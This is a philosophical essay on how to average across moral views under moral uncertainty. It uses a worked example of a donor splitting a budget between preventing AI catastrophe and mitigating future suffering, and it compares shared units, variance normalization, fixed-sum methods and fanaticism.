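To calculate the average, a person needs an intertheoretic comparison, which relates a unit of choiceworthiness on one view to a unit on another. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) explains that on many moral views, only the relative sizes of differences in choiceworthiness have meaning, so these views have no unit of their own. We can multiply all of a view's numbers by the same positive amount, or add the same amount to each, and still describe the same view, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Adding a constant doesn't affect which option MEC favors, because every option's average changes equally, but multiplying changes how much influence that view has on the average. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging without a common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

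Brian Tomasik gives an example on his website, Reducing Suffering. Jim has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before he dies. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores them at +10 and −1. A moderate negative utilitarian, who takes Jim's agony more seriously, thinks the suffering outweighed the happiness ten to one. Someone has 50% credence in each view and wants to know whether Jim's life was good on balance.

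If both views assign the same value to Jim's happiness, the negative utilitarian's scores are +10 for his happiness and −100 for his suffering. His life is then worth +9 on one view and −90 on the other, an average of −40.5. If both views instead assign the same value to his suffering, the negative utilitarian's scores are +0.1 and −1. His life is then worth +9 and −0.9, an average of +4.05. Jim's life, the two moral views and the credences are the same in both cases, but the verdict changes from bad to good.

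Tomasik relates this to the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so switching seems better. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is to use "your amount" as a unit when it stands for different sums in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching either gains or loses $10, so on average it gains nothing.

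The same puzzle arises in the worked example. Prevention is worth 2.625 times as much as mitigation on the symmetric view and 0.375 times as much on the tenfold view, so at 50% credence in each it is worth 1.5 times as much on average. But if we divide the value of mitigation by the value of prevention instead, mitigation is worth about 1.52 times as much on average. Counting in dollars resolves the puzzle about money, but Tomasik thinks that moral views have no equivalent of the dollar.

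He contrasts this with uncertainty about facts. Suppose we have settled on one measure of pleasure, based on activity in certain parts of the brain. A happy human scores 1, and two happy elephants together are equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants average 1.25, so it is better to create them than the human. But if the ½ and the 2 come from two different moral views about brain size, we could multiply all the numbers on the first view by 1,000. The human would then average 500.5 and the elephants 251. Since both versions of the first view recommend the same actions, Tomasik sees no reason to prefer either one.

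Rozendal finds the same problem in comparing whole futures. He considers a person with equal credence in the symmetric view and the tenfold view, and tries to average N, the value of creating a happy life relative to the disvalue of creating an equally unhappy one. In his perspective A, an unhappy life is worth −1 on both views, and a happy life is worth +1 on the symmetric view and +0.1 on the tenfold view, so the average N is 0.55. In perspective B, a happy life is worth +1 on both views, and an unhappy life is worth −1 on the symmetric view and −10 on the tenfold view. An unhappy life averages −5.5, so N is 1/5.5, or about 0.18.

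This reverses the verdict on his "Decent & Big" future, which contains twice as much happiness as suffering. The future averages +0.05 × 10²⁴ in perspective A, which makes it better than extinction, but −1.75 × 10²⁴ in perspective B, which makes it worse.

Rozendal objects that perspective A favours the symmetric view. At 50% credence, the average N can never fall below 0.5, even if happy lives count for almost nothing on the other view. With a hundredfold weight on suffering, it is still 0.505. He thinks perspective B represents uncertainty about moral weights more accurately, but it has the opposite bias, since the same hundredfold weight would bring the average N down to about 0.02. He does not settle on either perspective, and also considers comparing the views by the spread of their values, without asking what they have in common.

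### The worked example at 50% credence

Perspective A uses a shared suffering unit, which means that the views agree on how bad suffering is. The values in the earlier table are already in this unit. At 50% credence, the averages are:

- prevention: 0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.60
- mitigation: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40

Perspective B uses a shared happiness unit. The good future is then worth +100 on both views, so we have to multiply everything on the tenfold view by ten. Prevention becomes worth 1.50 on that view and mitigation 4.00, and the averages are:

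- prevention: 0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 1.50 = 1.275
- mitigation: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 4.00 = 2.20

If every pound has the same effect, MEC puts the whole budget into prevention with the shared suffering unit and into mitigation with the shared happiness unit. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to split the money, because with constant returns MEC favours one option entirely unless both have the same expected choiceworthiness.

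The break-even credence is the credence in the tenfold view at which the averages are equal. Call it c. With the shared suffering unit, prevention is worth 1.05(1 − c) + 0.15c, and mitigation is worth 0.40 whatever c is. These are equal when c = 0.65/0.90, or about 72%. With the shared happiness unit, the equation is

1.05(1 − c) + 1.50c = 0.40(1 − c) + 4.00c,

which gives c = 0.65/3.15, or about 21%. A donor whose credence in the tenfold view is below 21% should therefore choose prevention with either unit, and a donor above 72% should choose mitigation. For everyone in between, the choice of unit decides the matter.

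If returns grow with the square root of spending, the split changes gradually. At 50% credence, putting the averages into the earlier formula for prevention's best share, P²/(P² + M²), gives about 69% with the shared suffering unit and about 25% with the shared happiness unit.

| Credence in the tenfold view | Prevention's share, shared suffering unit | Prevention's share, shared happiness unit |
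|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | 85% | 67% |
| 30% | 79% | 39% |
| 50% | 69% | 25% |
| 70% | 52% | 18% |
| 90% | 26% | 14% |
| 100% | 12% | 12% |

With the shared suffering unit, a donor who uses MEC at 50% credence makes the same choices as one who is certain that suffering counts about 1.8 times as much as happiness. With the shared happiness unit, the figure is about 5.5 times. These figures are the inverses of Rozendal's 0.55 and 0.18. The ranking in this example changes at a weight of about 2.9, so the two units give different rankings.

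The comparison also depends on how much suffering the good future contains. If it contains 20 units of suffering, then with the shared suffering unit, prevention is worth 0.85 on the symmetric view and −0.05 on the tenfold view. At 50% credence in each view, prevention averages 0.40, exactly tying with mitigation. With the shared happiness unit, it averages only 0.175, against 2.20 for mitigation.

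### Ways to fix the unit

Some people try to fix the unit using feelings they know firsthand. Someone with a migraine knows how bad it is, and learning more about neurons would not make it feel any better or worse. This helps in comparing humans with other animals. If we assume only pleasure and pain matter, we can hold the badness of human pain constant and treat a chicken's capacity for pain as an unknown fact. All the uncertainty is then about the chicken, so the two-envelopes problem does not arise.

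Choosing a common unit by holding a familiar value constant is much less useful for comparing happiness with suffering, because people know both at first hand. Holding the badness of agony constant gives a donor the shared suffering unit, while holding the goodness of joy constant gives them the shared happiness unit. They can't hold both constant because they are unsure about the relative importance of the two.

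A donor might still be surer about how bad agony is than about how good bliss is, which would be some reason to use the shared suffering unit. Surprisingly, this unit favours prevention at 50% credence. Being confident about the badness of suffering would lead the donor to spend less on reducing it, because all the remaining doubt would be about happiness, which matters less on the tenfold view.

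In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for principles that the views share. In his easiest case, Clara is certain that pleasure is good and pain is bad but unsure whether beauty also has value in itself. Pleasure has the same value whichever view is right, so she can use it as the unit and discount the value of beauty to reflect her doubt. Tarsney adds that if Clara believed in the two views for very different reasons, such as tying one to objective moral truths and the other to human attitudes, she could no longer assume that pleasure had the same value on both.

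Another of Tarsney's cases is closer to the donor's problem. Simone is unsure whether everyone's interests count equally or whether the interests of people below some threshold of well-being count double. Doubling could mean that the interests of the badly off matter more than Simone would otherwise think, or that those of the well off matter less. Tarsney thinks the answer depends on why someone would accept the view. The interests of the badly off matter more if deprivation is an extra evil on top of the unhappiness it causes, while the interests of the well off matter less if people who already have enough can't reasonably demand that others care equally about their welfare.

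We can apply the same test to suffering-focused views. Some people hold such a view because they think extreme suffering has a special badness or urgency that the symmetric view misses. For them, happiness has the same value on both views and suffering is worse on the suffering-focused one, so they should use the shared happiness unit. Others hold such a view because they think nobody misses out if a happy person never exists, or that each additional happy life adds less value than the one before. They doubt the value of creating happiness, which suggests using the shared suffering unit.

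This method does more to settle the question than the others considered here, because it replaces an abstract choice of scale with a question people can try to answer about their own reasons. But many people will find both kinds of reason plausible. They could treat the two kinds as versions of the tenfold view and divide their credence between them. The result would still lean towards mitigation, because the version on which suffering is worse has larger numbers. In the worked example, a donor with 50% credence in the tenfold view should prefer mitigation if more than about 18% of that credence rests on suffering being especially bad. An even division would give averages of about 0.94 for prevention and 1.30 for mitigation.

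*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarises William MacAskill's argument for a universal scale, which rests on an analogy with electric charge. An object has the same charge whatever unit people use to measure it. If choiceworthiness is similar, there is a fact about whether suffering is worse on the tenfold view than on the symmetric view or equally bad on both. The donor's question would then have an answer, but the donor still wouldn't know what it is, because a universal scale is compatible with the shared suffering unit, the shared happiness unit or something between them.

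Andrew Sepielli once proposed a more mechanical test. If two views agree on the ratio between two differences in value, we should assume that they also agree on the size of those differences. MacAskill objected that the test might give inconsistent results when two views agree on several such ratios. In the worked example, both views hold that twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so the test gives the shared suffering unit. Both also hold that twice as much happiness is twice as good, so the test gives the shared happiness unit too. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal.

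Jacob Ross suggests working backwards to a common unit from a judgment about what an uncertain person ought to do. Suppose a donor feels sure that prevention and mitigation would be equally good choices at 50% credence. In the worked example, that is true only if we multiply the tenfold view's numbers by 2.6, which is between the multipliers of 1 for the shared suffering unit and 10 for the shared happiness unit. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain why the comparison holds. The method is also hard for a donor to use, because it starts from a judgment about the split, which they were hoping MEC would provide.

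In Carr's approach, the donor assigns probabilities directly to the values each option might really have, without using theories, and averages those values. This avoids having to compare one theory with another, but the donor still has to decide which values are possible. If prevention and mitigation aren't really worth 1.05 and 0.40, they might be worth 0.15 and 0.40, or 1.50 and 4.00. Choosing between these pairs is the same problem as choosing a unit.

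### Doubts about comparing moral views at all

Critics such as Gustafsson and Torpman see the lack of a common unit as a reason to reject MEC in general. Tomasik agrees that there is no right way to rescale one moral view to match another, and advises against averaging over different moral weights. He accepts averaging when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether an animal can feel pain. For moral uncertainty, he prefers to think of his mind as a parliament whose factions bargain over how to share resources.

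Tarsney replies that some comparisons are possible even if others are not. Clara can compare her views about beauty without knowing how to compare utilitarianism with a strict ban on lying. Even someone certain about which moral view is right might think that duties to family and duties to country can't be weighed against each other, but that wouldn't mean investors should stop calculating expected returns. Tarsney therefore suggests that people average within groups of views they can compare, and use another procedure, such as following their best guess, only between groups.

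This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all averaging across moral views, but it is less clear that it helps the donor. The symmetric and tenfold views are closely related, since on both the value of a future depends only on its happiness and suffering. But they differ on how much suffering counts relative to happiness, and nothing else could serve as a unit. Unlike Clara's views, the donor's views share a fixed point only if there is a further reason for giving suffering more weight.

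Someone might accept the tenfold weight as a basic moral fact, with no further reason behind it. For cases like this, Tarsney proposes "rough comparability". Simone can assume that the interests of the badly off count between one and two times as much on the view that favours them as on the equal view. The donor can similarly assume that suffering is between one and ten times as bad on the tenfold view as on the symmetric view. With constant returns, MEC then recommends prevention if the donor's credence in the tenfold view is below about 21% and mitigation if it is above about 72%. Between those figures, it gives no definite answer. With square-root returns, a donor at 50% credence could justify giving prevention any share from about 25% to about 69%.

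## Setting the common unit by variance or range

The break-even credence is 72% with the shared suffering unit and 21% with the shared happiness unit, so a donor with no reason to prefer either unit may get no answer from MEC. Some philosophers therefore set aside the question of how the views compare and use statistical normalization. They rescale each view's scores separately so that every view has the same spread, and then take the average.

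### Range and variance in the worked example

Ted Lockhart proposed a simple version, which treats the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. If v is an option's score on some view, its rescaled score is

(v − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

This is range normalization, and it gives every view scores from 0 to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If there are n options and m is their mean score, the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance:

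σ = √[((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) / n].

The rescaled score is then (v − m)/σ. Subtracting the mean shifts every option's average by the same amount, so only dividing by σ affects the choice.

Suppose the donor can do nothing, spend everything on prevention or spend everything on mitigation. These options score 0, 1.05 and 0.40 on the symmetric view and 0, 0.15 and 0.40 on the tenfold view. The standard deviations are about 0.433 and 0.165.

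| Option | Symmetric, by range | Tenfold, by range | Symmetric, by variance | Tenfold, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Prevention | 1 | 0.38 | 1.31 | −0.20 |
| Mitigation | 0.38 | 1 | −0.19 | 1.31 |

The break-even credence in the tenfold view is just under 50% with either method, whichever unit the donor started from. In the shared happiness unit, the tenfold view's scores are ten times as large, but so are their range and standard deviation, so dividing by either one cancels the factor.

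The result is close to 50% because the two views happen to favor opposite options by similar ratios. Prevention is worth about 2.6 times as much as mitigation on the symmetric view, and mitigation is worth about 2.7 times as much as prevention on the tenfold view. If the good future contains 20 units of suffering, the ratios are no longer similar, and variance normalization gives a break-even credence of about 37%.

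### The argument from equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend variance with a principle of "equal say", which holds that two views in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence on what that person does. A badly chosen unit can violate this principle. For example, average utilitarianism ranks populations by average welfare, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If we set the unit so that choices in a world with one person matter equally on both views, the total view will determine almost every choice in a world of billions, even for someone who thinks it much less likely. If we match the views at a population of 10¹⁰⁰ instead, the average view will determine almost every choice.

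Range normalization can also fail this test because it depends only on the two most extreme scores. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a view on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. If we equalize the ranges over everything the person might do, one lie is as bad on the second view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first. The person should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save their family. Variance normalization reduces this effect because a view that puts many options at each extreme has a large variance for its range.

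In the formal case for variance, each view is a point in a space with one axis for each option. A view that gives every option the same score lies on the diagonal and has no influence on any choice, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a view's influence by its distance from the diagonal. With only prevention and mitigation as options, the symmetric view is the point (1.05, 0.40), about 0.46 from the diagonal, and the tenfold view is the point (0.15, 0.40), about 0.18 away. In general, the nearest point on the diagonal gives every option the view's mean score, so the distance is σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the view's scores and n is the number of options. Since n is the same for all views, giving them equal influence means giving them equal variance.

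This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we measure it by the largest gap on any one axis, the same argument supports range normalization. If we add up the gaps on all the axes, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, though it has the advantage of treating all directions alike.

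Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also use voting power to argue for variance. Suppose we know nothing about how a person's credence is divided, and we add a tiny amount of credence in one view. The chance that this reverses the person's ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between the options' scores on that view. If only the chance of changing the decision mattered, we should equalize the average gap between pairs of options across views. But reversing a wide gap also matters more, on that view, than reversing a narrow one. Multiplying the chance by the size of the gain gives a quantity proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure that both of their arguments can support.

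### Dependence on the list of options

If we remove "do nothing" from the list, any method of this kind puts the two remaining options the same distance apart on both views, but in opposite order. The break-even credence is then 50%, whatever the original scores were. The donor sides with the more probable view, even if prevention is a million times better than mitigation on one view and only slightly worse on the other. MEC was attractive partly because it took account of such differences in stakes.

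Adding a project to the list can change the result substantially. Suppose a fourth project would speed up space settlement, adding about 5.6 units of happiness and 0.56 units of suffering. This project is worth 5 on the symmetric view and 0 on the tenfold view. Including it raises the symmetric view's standard deviation from 0.43 to 1.99, so after rescaling, that view's preference for prevention over mitigation is less than a quarter of its former size. The break-even credence between prevention and mitigation falls to about 18%.

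At 30% credence in the tenfold view, the donor now ranks the settlement project first, mitigation second and prevention third. If the project falls through and the donor repeats the calculation without it, prevention ranks above mitigation, although nothing about either has changed.

Even an option that nobody would choose can have this effect. Suppose the settlement project is replaced with one that would add 2 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. The new project is worth 0 on the symmetric view and −1.8 on the tenfold view, so doing nothing is at least as good on both. But it widens the tenfold view's spread, and the break-even credence rises to about 84%.

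| Options on the list | Break-even credence | Prevention's share at 50% credence, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and mitigation | 50% | 50% |
| The same, and do nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Those three, and the settlement project | 18% | 23% |
| Those three, and the project that is worthless or harmful | 84% | 78% |

The last two break-even credences lie outside the 21% to 72% range set by the two shared units. The method treats suffering as more than ten times as bad on the tenfold view as on the symmetric view when the list includes the settlement project, but only about half as bad when it includes the worthless project. It is hard to see why someone who holds the tenfold view would accept either comparison.

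Rescaling separately for each decision can also lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is because, with two options, it amounts to choosing the one most likely to be right, a rule that can produce such cycles. A donor whose views differ only in the weight they give suffering cannot end up in a cycle. As the weight increases, the ranking of any two options can reverse only once, so the donor always follows the view with the median weight. But a cycle could occur if the donor also took a different kind of moral view seriously, such as one that forbids certain acts.

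Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale each view once, over all the decisions a person might face. They weight these decisions by the probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence, so that the unit doesn't change as the person learns more. This removes the circles and also lets a decision matter more on one view than on another. They admit the method would be hard to use, but they are trying to explain what makes a choice correct, which doesn't require a practical procedure.

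For a donor concerned with the far future, the difficulty is severe, because nobody knows the full set of possible futures or how to weight them. In the worked example, if we equalize the views' variance over the good future, the empty failure and the suffering failure, counting each equally, the break-even credence is about 61%. If we instead weight these futures by their probabilities when the donor does nothing (80%, 19% and 1%), it is about 41%. If we keep the equal weights but add a future with ten times as much happiness as the good one, it is about 30%. The donor would have to choose the weights before using the method, and that seems no easier than choosing the unit.

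### Whether more can be at stake on one view

Andrew Sepielli objects that fairness applies to people, not theories. He argues that if little is at stake on one view, we should represent it that way, even if that view then has little influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving views equal say has any bearing on how they really compare. They suggest it could still be a sensible rule for decisions, either because the true comparison would give some views too much influence or because there is no true comparison.

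MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance only for views that cannot be compared. One of their candidates, the pairing of prioritarianism with utilitarianism, resembles the donor's problem. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but this could mean extra concern for them or reduced concern for everyone else. Both views hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but this agreement doesn't give a consistent common unit. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and that the utilitarian value of a life is its length in years while the prioritarian value is the square root of that length. One prioritarian unit then matches nine utilitarian units if the patients are 16, but more than sixteen if they are 64.

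The donor's views may be comparable, since the donor's reasons for favouring the tenfold view can support one of the two shared units. Normalization ignores these reasons, because it gives the tenfold view the same rescaled scores whatever they are. It therefore best suits a donor who has looked for reasons to compare the views and found none.

### Gustafsson's sequential argument

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that normalizing by range or variance over the available options can lead people to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every moral view they take seriously. The problem appears only over a series of choices, and it also affects acting on one's favourite moral theory, an approach he once defended.

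We can put his main example in the donor's terms. The donor has 50% credence in each of two views and knows that a new philosophical argument will soon raise one of them to 60%. A coin toss then determines which of two choices the donor faces:

- If it lands heads, a bold prevention project is worth 7 on the symmetric view and 1 on the tenfold view, while a safe project is worth 6 on both.
- If it lands tails, a bold mitigation project is worth 1 on the symmetric view and 7 on the tenfold view, and the safe project is again worth 6 on both.

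There are only two options each time, so a donor who uses variance or range normalization sides with the view that has 60% credence. They choose the bold project when that view favours it and the safe project otherwise. If the symmetric view is correct, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will support it. The donor then gets 7 or 6 depending on the coin, an average of 6.5. If the argument supports the other view, they get 6 or 1, an average of 3.5. Overall, the plan is worth

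0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3.

The calculation is the same if the tenfold view is correct. Always choosing the safe project is worth 6, so the donor knows in advance that their plan is worse in expectation whichever view is true. This result doesn't depend on comparing units across the two views, because each expectation uses only one view's scores.

The donor could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before hearing the new argument and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that this means ignoring moral evidence, and there is no good reason to give one moment authority over later ones. Another response is to rescale over all possible options. But on a view such as total utilitarianism there is no best or worst possible outcome, so the range is infinite and the variance may be undefined. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by weighting the options by their prior probabilities. Gustafsson finds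 it implausible that what someone should do today depends on probabilities they held before they had any evidence.

Gustafsson's objection to prior probabilities is weaker than the sequential argument. If the donor settles the weights once, the views have a fixed exchange rate, and he accepts that MEC with fixed exchange rates never leads to this kind of loss, even if the rates are arbitrary. He therefore thinks MEC might still be the best approach. A donor who gives every year can avoid the loss by choosing a unit and keeping it, but recalculating the unit from each year's list of projects brings back the problem.

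### Leicht's fixed-sum method

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, suggests giving each view the same number of points to divide among the options. If the number is s, an option with score c receives

c × s / (sum of all the options' scores).

The scores can't be negative. Leicht compares the method to an election in which each voter can divide a fixed number of votes among the candidates. With 100 points and the three original options, prevention gets about 72 points and mitigation 28 on the symmetric view, compared with about 27 and 73 on the tenfold view. The break-even credence is again just under 50%. Adding the settlement project lowers it to about 18%, much as it does with variance.

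Unlike range and variance normalization, this method can reflect different stakes even when there are only two options. Suppose the choice is between a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a hundred people with 101 each. Under average utilitarianism, the larger population gets about 49.75 points and the smaller about 50.25. Under total utilitarianism, the larger population gets nearly all the points. It therefore scores higher overall unless the person's credence in total utilitarianism is below about 0.5%.

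However, the result depends on where each view's scale starts. The scores so far measure improvement over doing nothing. We could instead score the whole expected future, counting an empty world as zero. Doing nothing, prevention and mitigation are then worth 79, 80.05 and 79.4 on the symmetric view, and 7, 7.15 and 7.4 on the tenfold view. The differences between options don't change, but the break-even credence falls from about 50% to 19%. Leicht thinks most moral views with numerical scores have a natural zero point. This example has two plausible ones, and they lead to different decisions. If only suffering counts, scores for the whole future are negative, so the donor would have to add an arbitrary constant before using the method.

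Splitting an option also changes the break-even credence. It rises from about 50% to 57% if the donor lists two equally good mitigation projects instead of one, because each view's points then cover more options. To address this, Leicht gives each half of a split option half the weight. This works for duplicates but not for the settlement project, which is a separate option.

Leicht also responds to the objection that some views are amplified versions of others, with the same priorities but more at stake. He suggests splitting such a view into parts. Someone who values everyone's welfare but gives extra value to their relatives' welfare could treat the general concern and the extra concern as two views. Similarly, a donor who thinks suffering is especially bad could separate the symmetric view from an additional concern about suffering. But the donor would then need a credence for each part,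 and their credence in the combined view does not determine these.

### Makins's proposal to use the donor's own desires

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the average but changes what goes into it. The agent asks how much they would want each option if a given moral view were true, taking into account everything they care about, including their own interests. If P(T) is their credence in view T and d(A|T) is how strongly they would want option A if T were true, the expected desirability of A is

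ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A|T₁) + P(T₂) × d(A|T₂) + …

All these numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so there are no separate scales to match. Makins defends comparing desires formed under different suppositions by pointing out that we make similar comparisons all the time, as when we want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. The method also works for moral views that give no scores, like the Ten Commandments, since a person can still consider how much they would want to avoid lying if lying were forbidden.

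Suppose a donor's desires match the symmetric view's scores when they imagine that view is true, and they care just as much about a given amount of suffering when they imagine the tenfold view is true. Their break-even credence is then 72%, as with the shared suffering unit. If they instead cared five times as much about suffering when imagining the tenfold view is true, their break-even credence would be about 34%. Adding the settlement project to the list doesn't change either figure unless it also changes what the donor wants.

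This approach avoids the main weakness of variance normalization, but it gives less guidance to a donor who wants to know how much they ought to care. Two donors with the same credences could rationally divide their budgets in opposite ways, and someone who would hardly care about suffering even if the tenfold view were true could rationally ignore that view. Makins accepts these results because the theory concerns how to pursue one's aims, and people can still criticise those aims on moral grounds. A donor unsure how much they would care about suffering if the tenfold view were true would need to settle that before dividing the budget.

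## When one moral view outweighs all others

Even if a donor chooses a common unit and keeps it, a view they consider very unlikely can determine the whole budget if its stakes are high enough, because MEC multiplies credence by stakes. Philosophers call this fanaticism, or swamping. In debates about the far future, people usually worry that views favouring huge happy populations will dominate in this way, but in the choice between prevention and mitigation, views on either side can dominate.

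### Break-even credence and the weight on suffering

The examples so far have mostly used a tenfold weight on suffering. Suppose instead that suffering counts k times as much as happiness on the donor's suffering-focused view, and let c be the donor's credence in that view. With the shared suffering unit, prevention is worth 1/k + 0.05 on this view and mitigation is worth 0.40. The averages are equal when

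1.05(1 − c) + (1/k + 0.05)c = 0.40,

so the break-even credence is

c = 0.65 / (1 − 1/k).

With the shared happiness unit, we multiply the view's scores by k. Prevention is then worth 1 + 0.05k and mitigation 0.40k, and the equation becomes

1.05(1 − c) + (1 + 0.05k)c = 0.40(1 − c) + 0.40kc,

which gives

c = 0.65 / [0.35(k − 1)].

| Weight on suffering | Break-even credence, shared suffering unit | Break-even credence, shared happiness unit |
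|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 21% |
| 100 | 66% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 0.19% |

With the shared suffering unit, a larger weight only makes happiness matter less on the suffering-focused view. The value of prevention on that view falls towards 0.05 but no further, so the break-even credence never drops below 65%. With the shared happiness unit, a larger weight makes suffering worse without limit, so the break-even credence keeps falling towards zero.

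MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should lead people to give suffering some extra weight, because on some plausible views it matters more than happiness and on others the two matter equally. How much extra depends heavily on whether the views are compared using a shared unit of suffering or of happiness. A donor with 5% credence that suffering matters a thousand times as much as happiness, and 95% credence that they matter equally, should act as if suffering mattered 1.05 times as much with the shared suffering unit and about 51 times as much with the shared happiness unit. If returns grow with the square root of spending, preventing AI catastrophe gets 86% of the budget in the first case and 3% in the second.

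High stakes can also favour prevention. Suppose the donor's suffering-focused view counts only suffering, and the good future contains 10,000 units of happiness instead of 100, with failures unchanged. Prevention is then worth 100.05 on the symmetric view and still 0.05 on the suffering-focused view. With the shared suffering unit, MEC recommends prevention whenever the donor's credence in the symmetric view is above 0.35%. If returns are constant, a donor who is 99% sure that happiness counts for nothing would therefore spend the whole budget on prevention, almost entirely for the sake of future happiness.

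### Greaves and Ord on large populations

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, showed that large populations produce this effect systematically. They compared several ways of valuing a population of n people whose average well-being is w:

- On the Total View, its value is n × w. The symmetric view is of this kind.
- On the Average View, its value is w.
- On variable value views, its value is roughly w × g(n), where g rises with n but levels off, so each extra person eventually adds very little.
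- On person-affecting views, only some people's well-being counts, such as that of people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose.

In one scenario, an action would make people alive today slightly better off but add a small risk of extinction.

1. On the Total View, the expected loss from the action is the added risk multiplied by the well-being of everyone who might live later, minus the small gain to people today. If future lives are good on average, this loss grows without limit as the possible future population grows.
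2. On the other views, the case for the action has a ceiling. For example, the gain to people alive today is the same however many people might come later.
3. MEC multiplies each of these amounts by the donor's credence. If the loss on the Total View is L, the ceiling on the other views is B and the credence in the Total View is t, avoiding the risk has the higher average whenever t × L is greater than (1 − t) × B. A large enough future population makes this true for any t above zero.

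The choice of common unit affects how large the population has to be, but the conclusion holds for any unit that doesn't change with population size. The same reasoning applies to a costly project to settle other planets.

Greaves and Ord then ask whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that people today could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The future would contain 70 trillion lives, so the lower risk is worth 700 million lives in expectation, while the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million. If the Total View and a person-affecting view assign the same value to a present person's well-being, the net benefit on the Total View is 99 times as large as the net cost on the person-affecting view. The Total View then prevails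 if credence in it is more than about 1% of the credence in the person-affecting view. In their space settlement example, which assumes 100,000 new planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

The view that outweighs the others is often a "critical level" view, on which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a level α. Someone with 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a critical level view should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with a critical level of α/5. If future lives were mediocre and the critical level high, a large number of them would count against humanity's survival.

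Tarsney and Thomas argue that the result may not even require credence in views that add up the value of separate lives. Other views can behave like additive ones when there is a large background population that our choices don't affect, and Tarsney and Thomas think the real background population may be large enough.

### Rozendal's reply

Greaves and Ord argue that to avoid being outweighed, a rival view would have to favor the risky action by an amount that grew without limit as the threatened population grew. They doubt that any plausible view they left out would meet this condition.

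Rozendal points out that the stakes can grow without limit on moderately suffering-focused views as well as on the Total View. The two views disagree about whether some futures are better than extinction. Adding more lives to such a future in the same proportions makes it better without limit on the Total View and worse without limit on the suffering-focused view, so knowing that the population is huge doesn't tell us which view will dominate.

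In the worked example, if every future contains a million times as much happiness and suffering, every score is a million times larger on both views, so the break-even credences are still 72% and 21%. A larger future therefore gives a donor reason to pay less attention to average and person-affecting views, but it doesn't help them choose between the symmetric and tenfold views. That choice depends on how much happiness the good future contains compared with the suffering in a failure, and on which unit to use.

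Rozendal also considers the idea that arithmetic cannot settle disagreements this large. He replies that any point at which stakes become too large to average would be arbitrary, and that the idea probably reflects a known bias toward treating all very large numbers as similar. If one action is as bad as 10²³ deaths on one view, and another is as bad as 10²⁴ deaths on a second view, the difference is 900 sextillion deaths, which seems too many to ignore. This is a good reply if the views share a unit, but a donor who cannot find a shared unit doesn't know which number is larger.

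### Lexical views and infinite stakes

MEC gives no useful answer if we represent a lexical view, which always puts reducing suffering first, by giving the suffering failure a value of minus infinity. Prevention leaves a 0.95% chance of a suffering failure and mitigation leaves a 0.6% chance, but multiplying minus infinity by either probability still gives minus infinity. The two options therefore tie, even for a donor who is certain of the lexical view.

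Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers a repair based on work by Chen and Rubio. Chen and Rubio use an infinite number, ω, from surreal arithmetic, in which 0.95% of ω is larger than 0.6% of ω. This allows the lexical view to favour mitigation. But any ordinary fraction of ω is larger than every finite number. If all the donor's other views have finite stakes, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the lexical view is correct would put the whole budget into mitigation.

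MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99% sure he should tell it, but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the lie scores minus infinity on that view, MEC forbids it. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Both options then average minus infinity. If an option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, it has no average at all. They think every real choice has this problem, and that it "simply breaks MEC".

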